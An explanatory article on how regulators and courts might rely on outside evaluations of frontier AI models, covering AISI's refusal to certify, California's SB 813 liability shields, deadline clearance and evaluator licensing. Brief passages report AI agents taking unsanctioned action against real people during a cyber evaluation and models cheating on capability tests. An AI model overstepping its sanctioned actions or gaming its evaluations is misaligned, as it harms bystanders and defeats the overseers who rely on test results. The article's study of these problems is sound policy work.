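# Regulatory Reliance on Outside Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

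## What it means for a regulator to rely on an outside evaluation

A regulator relies on an outside evaluation when it uses someone else's assessment of an AI model in place of some or all of its own. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them and often by the developer's revenue as well. An outside evaluation is an assessment of a frontier model, or of its safeguards, by a body other than the developer and the regulator. Calls for such evaluations have multiplied in the United States. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals there.

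An outside laboratory might test a developer's new model for two weeks before its release and report to the regulator that the model cannot break into a company's computer network without expert human help. The regulator could put the report aside and test the model from scratch. It could treat the report as one piece of evidence beside the developer's own tests. It could show "deference", which here means accepting the conclusion without redoing the work unless a stated reason to reopen it appears. Or it could go further and promise that the developer will not face certain penalties if the model later proves dangerous. Retesting takes the most staff time. A promise of protection is the largest concession, because it commits the state before anyone has seen how people use the model.

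### The parties

The developer builds the model, knows the most about it and wants to release it. The evaluator tests it. The regulator has legal powers over the developer, such as demanding information or imposing fines. A court usually becomes involved later, when someone claims to have been harmed and the judge has to decide how much weight to give the evaluation the model passed. A standards body writes the technical specifications that tests and products should follow. This last role is still largely unfilled for frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, wrote in an August 2025 report on third-party assessments that the field lacked technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

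Outside evaluators differ in how independent they are of the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, distinguishes evaluation by the developer itself (first-party), by its contractors (second-party) and by people with no commercial or contractual tie to it (third-party). A contractor's report is still an outside evaluation in the broad sense, but a regulator has less reason to assume that its writers were free to report findings the client would dislike.

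An evaluator can also belong to the state without being a regulator. The main example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was launched as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator and will not determine regulation. Another British authority that acted on the institute's findings would therefore be relying on an outside evaluation, although both bodies answer to the same government.

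### Testing a model, auditing a company, certifying a product

People often use the words for these activities interchangeably, and Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI* that the words risk losing their meaning. The differences matter a great deal when the activities have legal consequences.

Tests measure what a model does, and AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post, describes the main kinds. Some are large sets of questions with automatic scoring. Others are tasks for agents, which are models with software tools that let them act over many steps. In a "capture the flag" task, the agent has to find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. Human experts also probe models by hand, and in "uplift" studies researchers compare how well people do a task using the AI with how well they do it using existing tools such as internet search.

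An audit checks whether a developer's practices and controls meet stated requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for assessments of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. In the hypothetical case, an auditor would ask whether the company ran the tests its own policy requires, who approved the release, and how well the company guards the model against theft. A company that faithfully followed a poor policy could pass that audit and still release a dangerous model.

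Certification is a declaration by a body with recognised authority that a product meets a requirement. It is useful because buyers, officials and judges can act on it without examining the underlying evidence, so that evidence must meet a much higher standard than it would for an ordinary test report. According to AISI's post, an evaluator who wants to move from a score to a judgement about risk first needs a risk model, which is a worked-out path from a capability to real harm, and a threshold, which is the level of capability at which the risk becomes unacceptable without countermeasures. The evaluator then needs tests that cover the whole path and must decide in advance which scores count as crossing the threshold. AISI wrote that evaluators cannot translate results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling.

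Suppose the model in the hypothetical case solved 4 of 40 hacking tasks. That score is a measurement, while "it cannot break into a company network" is an inference that depends on whether the 40 tasks resemble a real break-in. AISI found that scores vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area does not mean the model would score low in others. "It is safe to release" is a much larger inference, because it also depends on who will have access and how well the safeguards work.

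### What exactly the regulator defers to

A regulator can defer to the evaluator, to the method or to the result, and each choice leaves a different thing unchecked.

Deference to the evaluator means the regulator vets an organisation once and then accepts what it produces. This is the idea behind the "independent verification organisation" in California's SB 813, a private assessor that government designates or licenses. Illinois SB 315 also addresses the choice of evaluator. A regulator that defers in this way gives up control over methods, which is sensible if methods change faster than rules can, but risky if the organisation later loses its skill or independence.

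A regulator that defers to the method approves a procedure and accepts the outcome from any competent tester who follows it. The EU AI Act contains a version of this in its presumption that products which meet a recognised harmonised standard also meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The weakness of this approach is that the procedure can become outdated. Ilott and Leung, the institute's then director and its chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* (November 2024) that "there is no one test which is the test" and that their staff had to combine several methods to get a full view of one model. A regulator that writes a single procedure into law assumes, contrary to that experience, that one method will be enough.

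Deference to the result is narrower, because the regulator adopts the finding of one report on one model and makes no commitment about the next report. Even that finding can become outdated. AISI describes an evaluation as a snapshot, and its post lists changes after release that could call for a new test, including new tools such as web search, extra training for a particular field, and outside discoveries about how to get better performance from a model.

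Before deferring to an evaluation, the regulator also has to know the evaluator's role. The Frontier Model Forum separates three functions. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its reasoning on paper. In a robustness assessment, the assessor applies its own methods. In supplementation, the assessor lends the developer expertise or extra hands, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that this work is less about evaluating safety claims. All three can produce a document under an outside organisation's name, so a regulator could mistake a supplementary study for an independent check and, in effect, defer to the developer.

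When a regulator attaches legal protection to passing an evaluation, it creates a safe harbour, a rule that shields a developer from some liability or enforcement if it followed a specified procedure. "Safe harbour" can also mean protection for good-faith outside researchers against account bans or legal action by the companies whose models they test. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two meanings.

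### Why regulators want to rely on others

The most obvious reason for a regulator to rely on an outside evaluation is that it lacks the staff to do its own. Ilott and Leung reported that building the institute's test suites had taken thousands of hours, and that its team had evaluated 16 models in the first year. Few regulators starting from nothing could match that. Bommasani and colleagues add that thousands of people outside the companies are willing to evaluate risks, and that they have a wider range of backgrounds than any internal team. But the Frontier Model Forum counts few organisations able to assess frontier models rigorously and securely, so a regulator that is short of experts may find that outside evaluators are short of them too.

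Access is another reason to rely on an outside evaluation. According to AISI's post, a good test requires a "helpful only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers also need to be able to switch off safeguards, train the model further, and talk regularly with the developer's engineers. A company can more easily give all this to one trusted laboratory than to every authority with an interest. Some tests also draw on secret knowledge about weapons or attacks, which the UK government gave in 2023 as a reason why only governments could run them.

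However, the institute receives models before release under voluntary agreements, so it can lose access. In October 2026, The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cited reports from September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute had stated in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator that relied on the institute's reports would have had no legal power of its own to ensure that they continued.

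Relying on an outside evaluation also saves time. AISI sorted its tests into tiers. The light, automated tier takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. The standard tier, which includes manual work, takes about as long for the tests alone, and the deepest tier can take several weeks. A regulator that repeated the evaluation from scratch after each outside report would add that time to every release.

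Independence is a separate reason to rely on outside evaluations. It concerns the quality of the evidence, so it would hold even for a well-staffed regulator. The European think tank interface compares relying on internal assessment alone to letting companies write their own tests and grade themselves. It points out that EU law requires outside assessment in other safety-critical industries, even for products such as syringes and boilers. This comparison is a fair argument for having outside assessors, but a much weaker one for trusting their conclusions to the same degree, because evaluators of frontier models lack the settled standards that boiler inspectors work from. Still, without an outside report, a regulator would often have to rely on the developer's own account. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations took place inside the leading companies and that nobody outside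 could verify the results.

### How an evaluator's error becomes an error of the state

A regulator that defers completely to an outside evaluator takes on the evaluator's errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that the evaluator's false-pass rate, the probability that it passes a model that should fail, is 10 percent. The regulator's false-pass rate is then 10 percent too. If the regulator also requires a second test with the same false-pass rate, and the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, a model that should fail passes both with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the second test mostly misses the same models as the first, the figure stays close to 10 percent.

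The value of a second evaluation depends on how much it differs from the first. Replication, in which another assessor reruns the same test, can reveal faulty code or an unlucky choice of settings, but not that the test measures the wrong thing. When many developers use the same approved evaluator or method, one blind spot affects the evaluations of all their models.

A finding that a model lacks a capability, like the one in the hypothetical report, is the hardest kind to rely on. One successful break-in proves that a model can do it under the conditions of the test, but a series of failures may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation", and AISI admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a determined attacker might get from a model. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be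 understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that cheaper evaluations can understate what models can do. This somewhat weakens the case for speed, because AISI had the least confidence in the quickest tier of tests, and a regulator short of time and staff is the most likely to settle for that tier.

Evaluators can make other mistakes. If they fail a harmless model, a regulator that defers to them holds back a useful product for no reason. They can also do damage while testing. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

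Even a careful report can mislead its readers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that readers may mistake pre-release evaluations for assurances of safety, and they call for disclosure of how much time and access the evaluator had, who paid for the work, and what the evaluator was free to publish. A regulator's endorsement makes this mistake more likely, because the public will reasonably assume the regulator did its own check.

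### The UK institute's view on certification

The UK institute, AISI, refused early on to let its evaluations serve as certification that a model is safe. In the institute's founding paper of 2023, the government said that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. On 24 October 2024, AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that its "sense" was that the science was "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. Three weeks later, Ilott and Leung said that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorsed the safety of a model.

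These statements combine a choice about the institute's role with a judgement about the science. However good the tests become, a government may still not want its testers to issue certificates.

Neither appears to have changed. In the institute's list of posts up to 26 October 2026, no title or summary mentions a revision, and in August 2026 Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* still described a body that neither approves nor bans models. This does not amount to a fresh endorsement of the 2024 judgement, and evaluation methods have changed considerably since then. In December 2025 AISI reported new statistical tools for judging how reliable its evaluators are, and closer analysis of the records that agents leave. But better methods have also revealed new problems. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber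 capability evaluations, and showed that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes the capability it measures. This evidence suggests that the 2024 caution is still right for findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

The institute has never argued against reliance as such. Ilott and Leung wrote that evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", and *Early lessons* sets the long-term goal of tying each capability threshold to evaluations with results defined in advance. By the institute's reasoning, the regulator in the hypothetical case could delay a release because of an adverse report or use a clean one to decide where to look next, but it would have no grounds for treating the clean report as proof that the model is safe.

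## How much legal protection a passed evaluation should give

A regulator that doubts a clean report can ask for more tests, but a court has fewer options because it is deciding whether the developer must pay for a loss that has already happened. If the developer presents a certificate from an outside evaluator, the judge needs a rule for how the certificate affects the claim. There are four main rules, and California's legislators wrote three of them into successive versions of one bill in about a year and a half.

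### From evidence to immunity

Under ordinary California law, people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant, the person who sues, generally has to prove that the developer probably failed to take such care and that this failure caused the harm. The four rules depart from this starting point to different degrees.

**Admissible evidence.** The judge or jury may consider the certificate alongside other evidence, such as internal emails and expert testimony. The claimant still has to prove carelessness. The developer has to persuade the court that the certificate is relevant to the particular failing alleged, and the claimant can reply that the tests were too limited or the evaluator lacked information.

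**Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.** If the developer proves that it had the certificate, the court assumes that it took reasonable care until the claimant rebuts that assumption. How much this protects the developer depends on what the claimant must show. Some presumptions disappear as soon as the claimant brings evidence that could support the opposite finding. Others remain until the claimant proves the opposite, and a legislature can require unusually strong proof. The first kind adds little protection in a negligence case, because the claimant already has to bring evidence of carelessness.

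Under an **affirmative defence**, the claim fails if the developer proves a fact named in the law, even if the claimant has shown carelessness. The protection this gives depends on which fact the legislature chooses. If the developer only has to prove that an approved body had certified the model, one document is enough. If it has to prove that it followed the approved procedure throughout and told the evaluator everything it knew, it has to open its records, and the claimant can dispute each step.

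**Full immunity** bars the claim whatever the claimant could prove, including deliberate wrongdoing. The developer only has to show that it belongs to the protected group. A judge can dismiss the case at the start, before the claimant has seen any internal documents.

A broad affirmative defence differs little from immunity in practice. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the California bill, described the bill's affirmative defence as "near total immunity".

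### What happened to the shield in California's SB 813

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep patient records. CalMatters' record of the bill, *SB 813* (2026), shows that the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text on 26 March 2025 with a plan for certifying AI. The state Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. These were the forerunners of today's independent verification organisations (IVOs).

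The March version contained the affirmative defence, which let a defendant defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage by proving that one of these organisations had certified the AI at the time of the claimant's injuries. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. Because the text did not limit the defence to developers, the Senate Judiciary Committee read it as also protecting companies that deploy AI products. Its staff imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but sends its vehicles out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. In that case, the pedestrian's family could not recover from either the company or the developer.

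McNerney agreed to amendments in response to that analysis. The 1 May 2025 version gave only developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the vehicle company in the example would have lost its protection. Claimants could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". This looks like the kind of presumption that disappears easily, although the wording left some doubt about whether the judge had to find the evidence convincing or merely contrary.

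The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which estimated the cost to the state, warned that the presumption might encourage people to pursue claims they would otherwise have dropped and might make trials more complex. It put staff costs at about $10,500 for each court day. The first prediction is odd, because the presumption favoured defendants. The second is plausible, because lawyers could also have argued over whether the certificate was any good.

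The Appropriations Committee held the bill on 23 May 2025, and it did not move again that year. The amendments of 5 January 2026 removed the presumption. That version created a state commission to designate IVOs and had no clause about lawsuits. The bill history lists the changes as the author's amendments and gives no reason for them.

The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the affirmative defence, and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity jointly urged McNerney to remove the shield altogether. But these groups wrote before the April 2025 hearing, about the affirmative defence, so their letters do not establish who secured the removal of the weaker presumption eight months later.

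The bill passed the Senate on 27 January 2026 without any rule on what a certificate would mean in court. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records that McNerney agreed to add one at the Assembly hearing on 1 July, along with other changes that responded to comments from interested groups. The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Under section 8898.4(b) of the Government Code, in a lawsuit alleging that an AI system or model caused harm, the fact that an audit was performed according to a standard identified under the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action.

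This is the weakest of the four rules, with two small additions. The word "relevant" makes it hard for either side to exclude the audit as irrelevant, and "not conclusive" prevents a developer from arguing that the audit settles the case. The court otherwise decides how much weight to give the audit.

The clause concerns the fact that an audit took place, whatever the result, so a claimant could use an unfavourable audit to show that the developer had a warning. It does not require an IVO to have done the audit. The July draft referred to an audit "on the system or model", but the enacted text drops those words. Elsewhere the law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of internal controls, whereas an IVO's distinguishing feature is its expertise in assessing the risks of the AI itself. Anthropic drew the same distinction in its letter supporting the bill. A judge may therefore have to decide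 whether a test of what a model can do counts as "an audit" under this clause. If it doesn't, the developer can still offer the results under the ordinary rules of evidence, so the decision may make little practical difference.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the clause gives weight in lawsuits to "identified standards" that the law never defines, and that companies could end up having to buy audits that are meant to be voluntary. Under the law, failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable, and nobody has to hire an IVO. But a claimant may still argue that a careful developer would have commissioned an audit. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for IVOs, so courts may have few identified standards to work with before then.

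The bill's later analyses can easily mislead readers into thinking that it still contained the rebuttable presumption. The Senate's floor analysis from the end of August 2026 repeats the 2025 estimate of what the presumption would cost the courts, although CalMatters shows that the bill's text had not included the presumption since January.

### One lawsuit under the four rules

Suppose that the hypothetical laboratory that set a model 40 hacking tasks ran all of them in ordinary office networks and then certified the model. Four months after release, criminals use the model to attack the controllers that run the refrigeration in a wholesaler's medicine warehouse, and the stock spoils. The wholesaler cannot find the attackers, so it sues the developer for $20 million. The laboratory had never tested the model on industrial controllers, but the developer's files contain a message from before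 release in which an engineer reports that the model is surprisingly good at attacking them.

If the certificate is only evidence, the developer shows it to the jury and the wholesaler's expert explains that none of the 40 tasks involved a controller. The certificate is then barely relevant to this attack. The engineer's message matters much more, because it suggests that the developer knew of a danger the laboratory had not examined. The wholesaler still has to prove that a reasonable developer would have acted on the message and that the attack would have failed without the model. It could lose on either point, and the certificate doesn't help the developer dispute the second.

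The presumption in the May 2025 text attached to a certified model as a whole, so the developer starts with an advantage even though the laboratory never tested for this kind of attack. The gap in the tests may not be enough to overturn the presumption, because it is a shortcoming in the laboratory's work and the case is about the developer's care. The engineer's message probably would be enough, so much depends on whether the wholesaler can demand the developer's files before the judge applies the presumption. A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting the presumption to the kinds of harm the evaluation covered. A certificate based on office networks would then give the developer no presumption here.

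Under the affirmative defence in the March 2025 text, by contrast, the claim ends if the developer proves that the model held a certificate on the day the refrigeration failed, unless the wholesaler can show intentional misconduct. Ignoring the engineer's message was careless and perhaps reckless, but neither amounts to intending harm.

Under the March text, the defence also depended on whether the developer held a certificate on the date of the injury, not on the date of release. A developer that released a model carelessly would have had the defence if it obtained a certificate before the injury. If a careful developer's certificate had expired a week before the attack, it would have had to fight the case under ordinary law. The defence covered only personal injury and property damage, so it would not have applied to the wholesaler's financial loss if the criminals had only stolen customer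 lists.

With full immunity, the judge dismisses the claim and the wholesaler never learns that the message exists.

The results would change if the developer had behaved better or worse. The table compares three versions of the facts. In each, the wholesaler can prove that the model made the attack possible.

| Rule | Nobody at the developer knew about the danger | The developer ignored the engineer's message | The developer deliberately hid the message from the laboratory |
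|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | Developer probably wins, possibly after a full trial | Wholesaler can win | Wholesaler can win |
| Rebuttable presumption (May 2025 text) | Developer probably wins, perhaps before trial | Wholesaler can win if it obtains the message | Wholesaler can win if it obtains the message |
| Affirmative defence (March 2025 text) | Developer wins | Developer wins | Wholesaler can win if the court finds intentional misconduct |
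| Full immunity | Developer wins | Developer wins | Developer wins |

A careful developer does well under every rule. Stronger protection lets it win earlier and with lower legal costs, which could be worth a lot to a company facing many lawsuits. But a careless developer gains far more, because an affirmative defence lets it win a case it could well have lost. Whether such a defence is justified therefore depends heavily on how reliably certification screens out careless developers. When an evaluator wrongly passes a dangerous model, the people harmed by that model also lose their claim.

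### Offering protection in exchange for certification

Supporters of a liability shield usually argue that developers need a reason to seek certification because it is voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who opt in. In return, those developers would be protected from tort liability (private claims for wrongful harm) when customers misuse their models, but not when a model causes harm in ordinary use.

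The 2025 versions of SB 813 offered much broader protection. The reasoning in the bill's opening findings was that private organisations with specialist knowledge could revise their standards as the technology changed, and that a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and reward developers for taking extra care. A group of academics and civil society experts added that AI was changing too quickly for traditional agencies and that companies needed legal clarity.

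The Senate Judiciary Committee objected that a shield would weaken the incentive it was supposed to create. Once a model was certified, the developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. Companies using the model would have a reason to avoid looking, because if they didn't look, nobody could show that they had caused harm intentionally.

The bill addressed this by requiring each certifying organisation to have a plan for dealing with developers that broke its rules after certification, and to withdraw the certificate from any model that no longer met its requirements. A developer that stopped taking care could therefore lose its protection. However, the objection is still stronger than this reply, because these requirements work only if the organisation finds out about the lapse. Lawsuits are one way that documents like the engineer's message come to light, and the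 affirmative defence would have removed most claimants' reason to sue.

Another objection was that certifying organisations would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier, predicted the opposite, arguing that companies would compete to be verified because buyers would prefer verified products. That prediction is reasonable when a certificate's value depends only on its reputation, but Fathom was discussing a 2026 version of the bill, which offered no legal shield. If every certificate carries the same legal protection, a company that mainly wants that protection gets as much of it from a lenient certifier as from a strict one.

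The Attorney General could have removed a certifier's designation, for example if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that the office could monitor certifiers continuously, and noted that the only penalty for certifiers was losing their designation, however serious their misconduct.

The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts did not need a special rule. If a certifier's standards are good, a developer can already argue that meeting them amounted to reasonable care. If the standards are poor, injured people should not lose their claims because of them. Supporters of the rule can fairly reply that this leaves a developer unsure whether it did enough until a jury decides. The strength of that reply depends on how much the fear of lawsuits discourages useful releases or voluntary testing. The bill's findings asserted this effect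 but did not quantify it.

Immunity also makes injured people bear losses they are not responsible for, as the Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out. Ball's narrower bargain addresses part of this problem, because customers who misuse a model remain liable, as do developers whose models fail in ordinary use. The vehicle company that ignored safety problems would have no immunity. But the warehouse attack is a case of misuse, so the wholesaler could sue only criminals it cannot find, and Ball's limit would not help it.

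Developers may also not need a shield to take part. Committee staff suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. Anthropic later supported the enacted version of SB 813, which offers no shield. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law, in which it recommended that liability rules preserve accountability for severe harms and avoid "blanket safe harbors".

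This is weak evidence about a voluntary scheme. Supporting a bill is a much smaller burden for a company than submitting to a strict certifier. OpenAI's proposal would make evaluations and audits compulsory, so developers wouldn't need a reward for taking part. OpenAI also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks, which would itself benefit developers.

Khan (2026) calls the opposition to blanket safe harbours "a stance rather than a standard" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that shares its title with the OpenAI document. Congress would still have to define the standard of care, decide who may sue, and choose whether compliance is a safe harbour or only evidence of care. A law could avoid a "blanket" safe harbour and still contain a strong presumption, or an affirmative defence with a few exceptions.

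### Clearance by lapse of time

Clearance by lapse of time also lets a developer release a model that has not passed an evaluation if the evaluator misses its deadline. The clause that Khan criticises comes from the OpenAI proposal, which has no legal force. Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. If it did not finish in time because of a lack of staff, hardware or "other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

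A sensible argument for such a clause is that, without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a model indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. This would be particularly strange in OpenAI's design, where CAISI could delay a release by not finishing its work but could not stop one even after finding a serious danger. Khan accepts that there is legitimate value in not placing a single government censor between a company and its release.

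She objects that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest," because the model ships if CAISI is too busy. She also doubts that penalties after the event can make up for this in the worst cases, because holding a developer liable for a catastrophe does not undo it.

A queue can quickly defeat the requirement. Suppose that CAISI can evaluate two models at once, each evaluation takes 21 days, and the deadline is 30 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI will finish two evaluations on day 21, two on day 42, and the last on day 63. Three of the five developers may therefore release their models without a finished evaluation once the deadline passes. None of them has done anything wrong, but a developer that expected an unfavourable result would have a good reason to submit its model when the queue was longest.

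Khan proposes that the government either match CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations it must carry out, or replace automatic permission with something like a time-limited extension. In the example, an extra 15 days would allow CAISI to finish four of the five evaluations. An extension with a fixed end also still protects against indefinite delay. Starting the clock only once the developer has supplied the model and the access the testers need would also help, since otherwise a developer could use up the time by answering slowly.

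OpenAI's phrase "without penalty" also needs a clearer meaning. It most naturally means that the government would not punish a developer for releasing a model before CAISI had finished evaluating it. It need not protect the developer from lawsuits, and elsewhere in the proposal OpenAI keeps liability for severe harms. But if Congress combined the deadline with a presumption of reasonable care for every model that had "cleared" the process, a developer could receive that presumption in court merely because CAISI had a backlog. A statute could prevent this by giving the presumption only to models with a completed evaluation, and by requiring developers to disclose that a model released after a missed deadline had not completed one.

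## Who may evaluate, who chooses them and who pays

A law that gives weight to outside evaluations must also specify whose evaluations count. Legislators can control which organisations enter the market, who chooses the evaluator for each developer, and who pays. American lawmakers have so far concentrated on entry. Under the California and Illinois statutes and the main federal bill, the developer still hires its own evaluator.

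### Rules of entry

California has two statutes on the subject, both signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, from 1 January 2029 anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California (a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law) must first register with the Government Operations Agency. Auditors register by supplying their contact details, their accreditations, the laws they audit against and a written operating procedure. These requirements are mostly disclosure, and the briefing describes no test of an auditor's competence.

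AB 1405 is stricter about independence. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An engineer who ran a developer's security team until March, for example, could not audit that team for a new employer until the following March. As Mondaq describes it, this cooling-off rule applies only to people who have left the developer, not to auditors who hope to work there later. The general ban on conflicting interests might still apply to an auditor who is already negotiating a job with the developer.

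SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of IVOs. The enacted text in CalMatters' bill record requires applicants to submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. When it writes its criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and reaches its conclusions free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, which must cover misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

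The agency has to resolve whether a laboratory that only measures what models can do may register as an IVO. SB 813 defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, yet it also provides that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law in order to register. Such a laboratory is probably eligible, but the definitions do not make this explicit. The working groups that advise the agency must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the models best, but they work for companies that will be the IVOs' customers.

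Illinois made an audit compulsory but did less to control who performs it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, that SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to retain an independent third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety. The briefing describes no licence or register for auditors, and it covers competence in much more detail than independence. A developer that fails to get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. So the developer first decides whether its auditor is competent, and the Attorney General can challenge that choice afterwards.

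The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, would combine the two approaches. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would need an annual audit of whether they followed their own published safety framework. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on its findings. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate.

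A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and that every element of their assessment plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the second case, an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so IVOs would have good reason to document the weaknesses they find.

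Other parts of the bill weaken that incentive. The bill explicitly bans result-based pay for the compliance auditor but leaves the IVO's payment terms to regulations on conflicts of interest. A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. A supporter of the bill could justify capping an IVO's liability on the grounds that no small laboratory could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, so there might be no IVOs without some protection. That argument only weakly supports removing almost all liability.

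| Regime | Status at the end of November 2026 | How an evaluator qualifies | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 | Files information and meets independence rules | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; voluntary | State agency designates it as an IVO | Risks of an AI system or model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; annual audit from 2028 | Demonstrated competence and independence | The developer's compliance with the Illinois law |
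| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Pending bill | Demonstrated competence, no shared financial interest | The developer's compliance with its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Pending bill | Federal licence | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Democrat Lori Trahan as co-author, and it may change considerably before Congress votes on it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan says the Act would stop states from placing new audit and verification duties on developers, and names Illinois SB 315 as one of the Act's targets. SB 813 places no duty on developers, so the Act might not block it.

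Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only less strict state laws and would add audit requirements for the use of AI to build new AI models. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

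### Is it too early to designate evaluators?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 in a letter of 25 August 2026. It argued that California was creating a class of official evaluators before deciding which uses of AI needed outside checks or what those checks should cover. It also objected that the bill set few objective qualifications for applicants, requiring no minimum experience, record of comparable work, accreditation from a recognised body or independent validation of their methods. The Alliance warned that customers and courts would nonetheless treat the state's designation as a mark of quality.

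The letter concerned a version that legislators amended again before passing, but the enacted text still contains none of these minimums, so the complaint about qualifications describes the statute correctly. How much it matters depends on the criteria the agency writes, since the agency is free to require experience or validated methods. A strict experience requirement would also have a drawback, because few organisations have ever tested a frontier model, and most of those did so with the cooperation of the companies they would now assess.

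The Alliance instead recommended that companies run risk-management programmes and write impact assessments of their own products. This alternative is weaker because, although it may well improve how a company works, it gives a regulator no evidence from outside the company.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is more sympathetic to outside assessment, which it accepts could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it cautions that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to construct, that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. If CDT is right, an agency that licenses evaluators today can check their staff, finances and security fairly well but has much less evidence for judging their methods, so its entry rules will do more to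 ensure that evaluators are honest than that their findings are accurate.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

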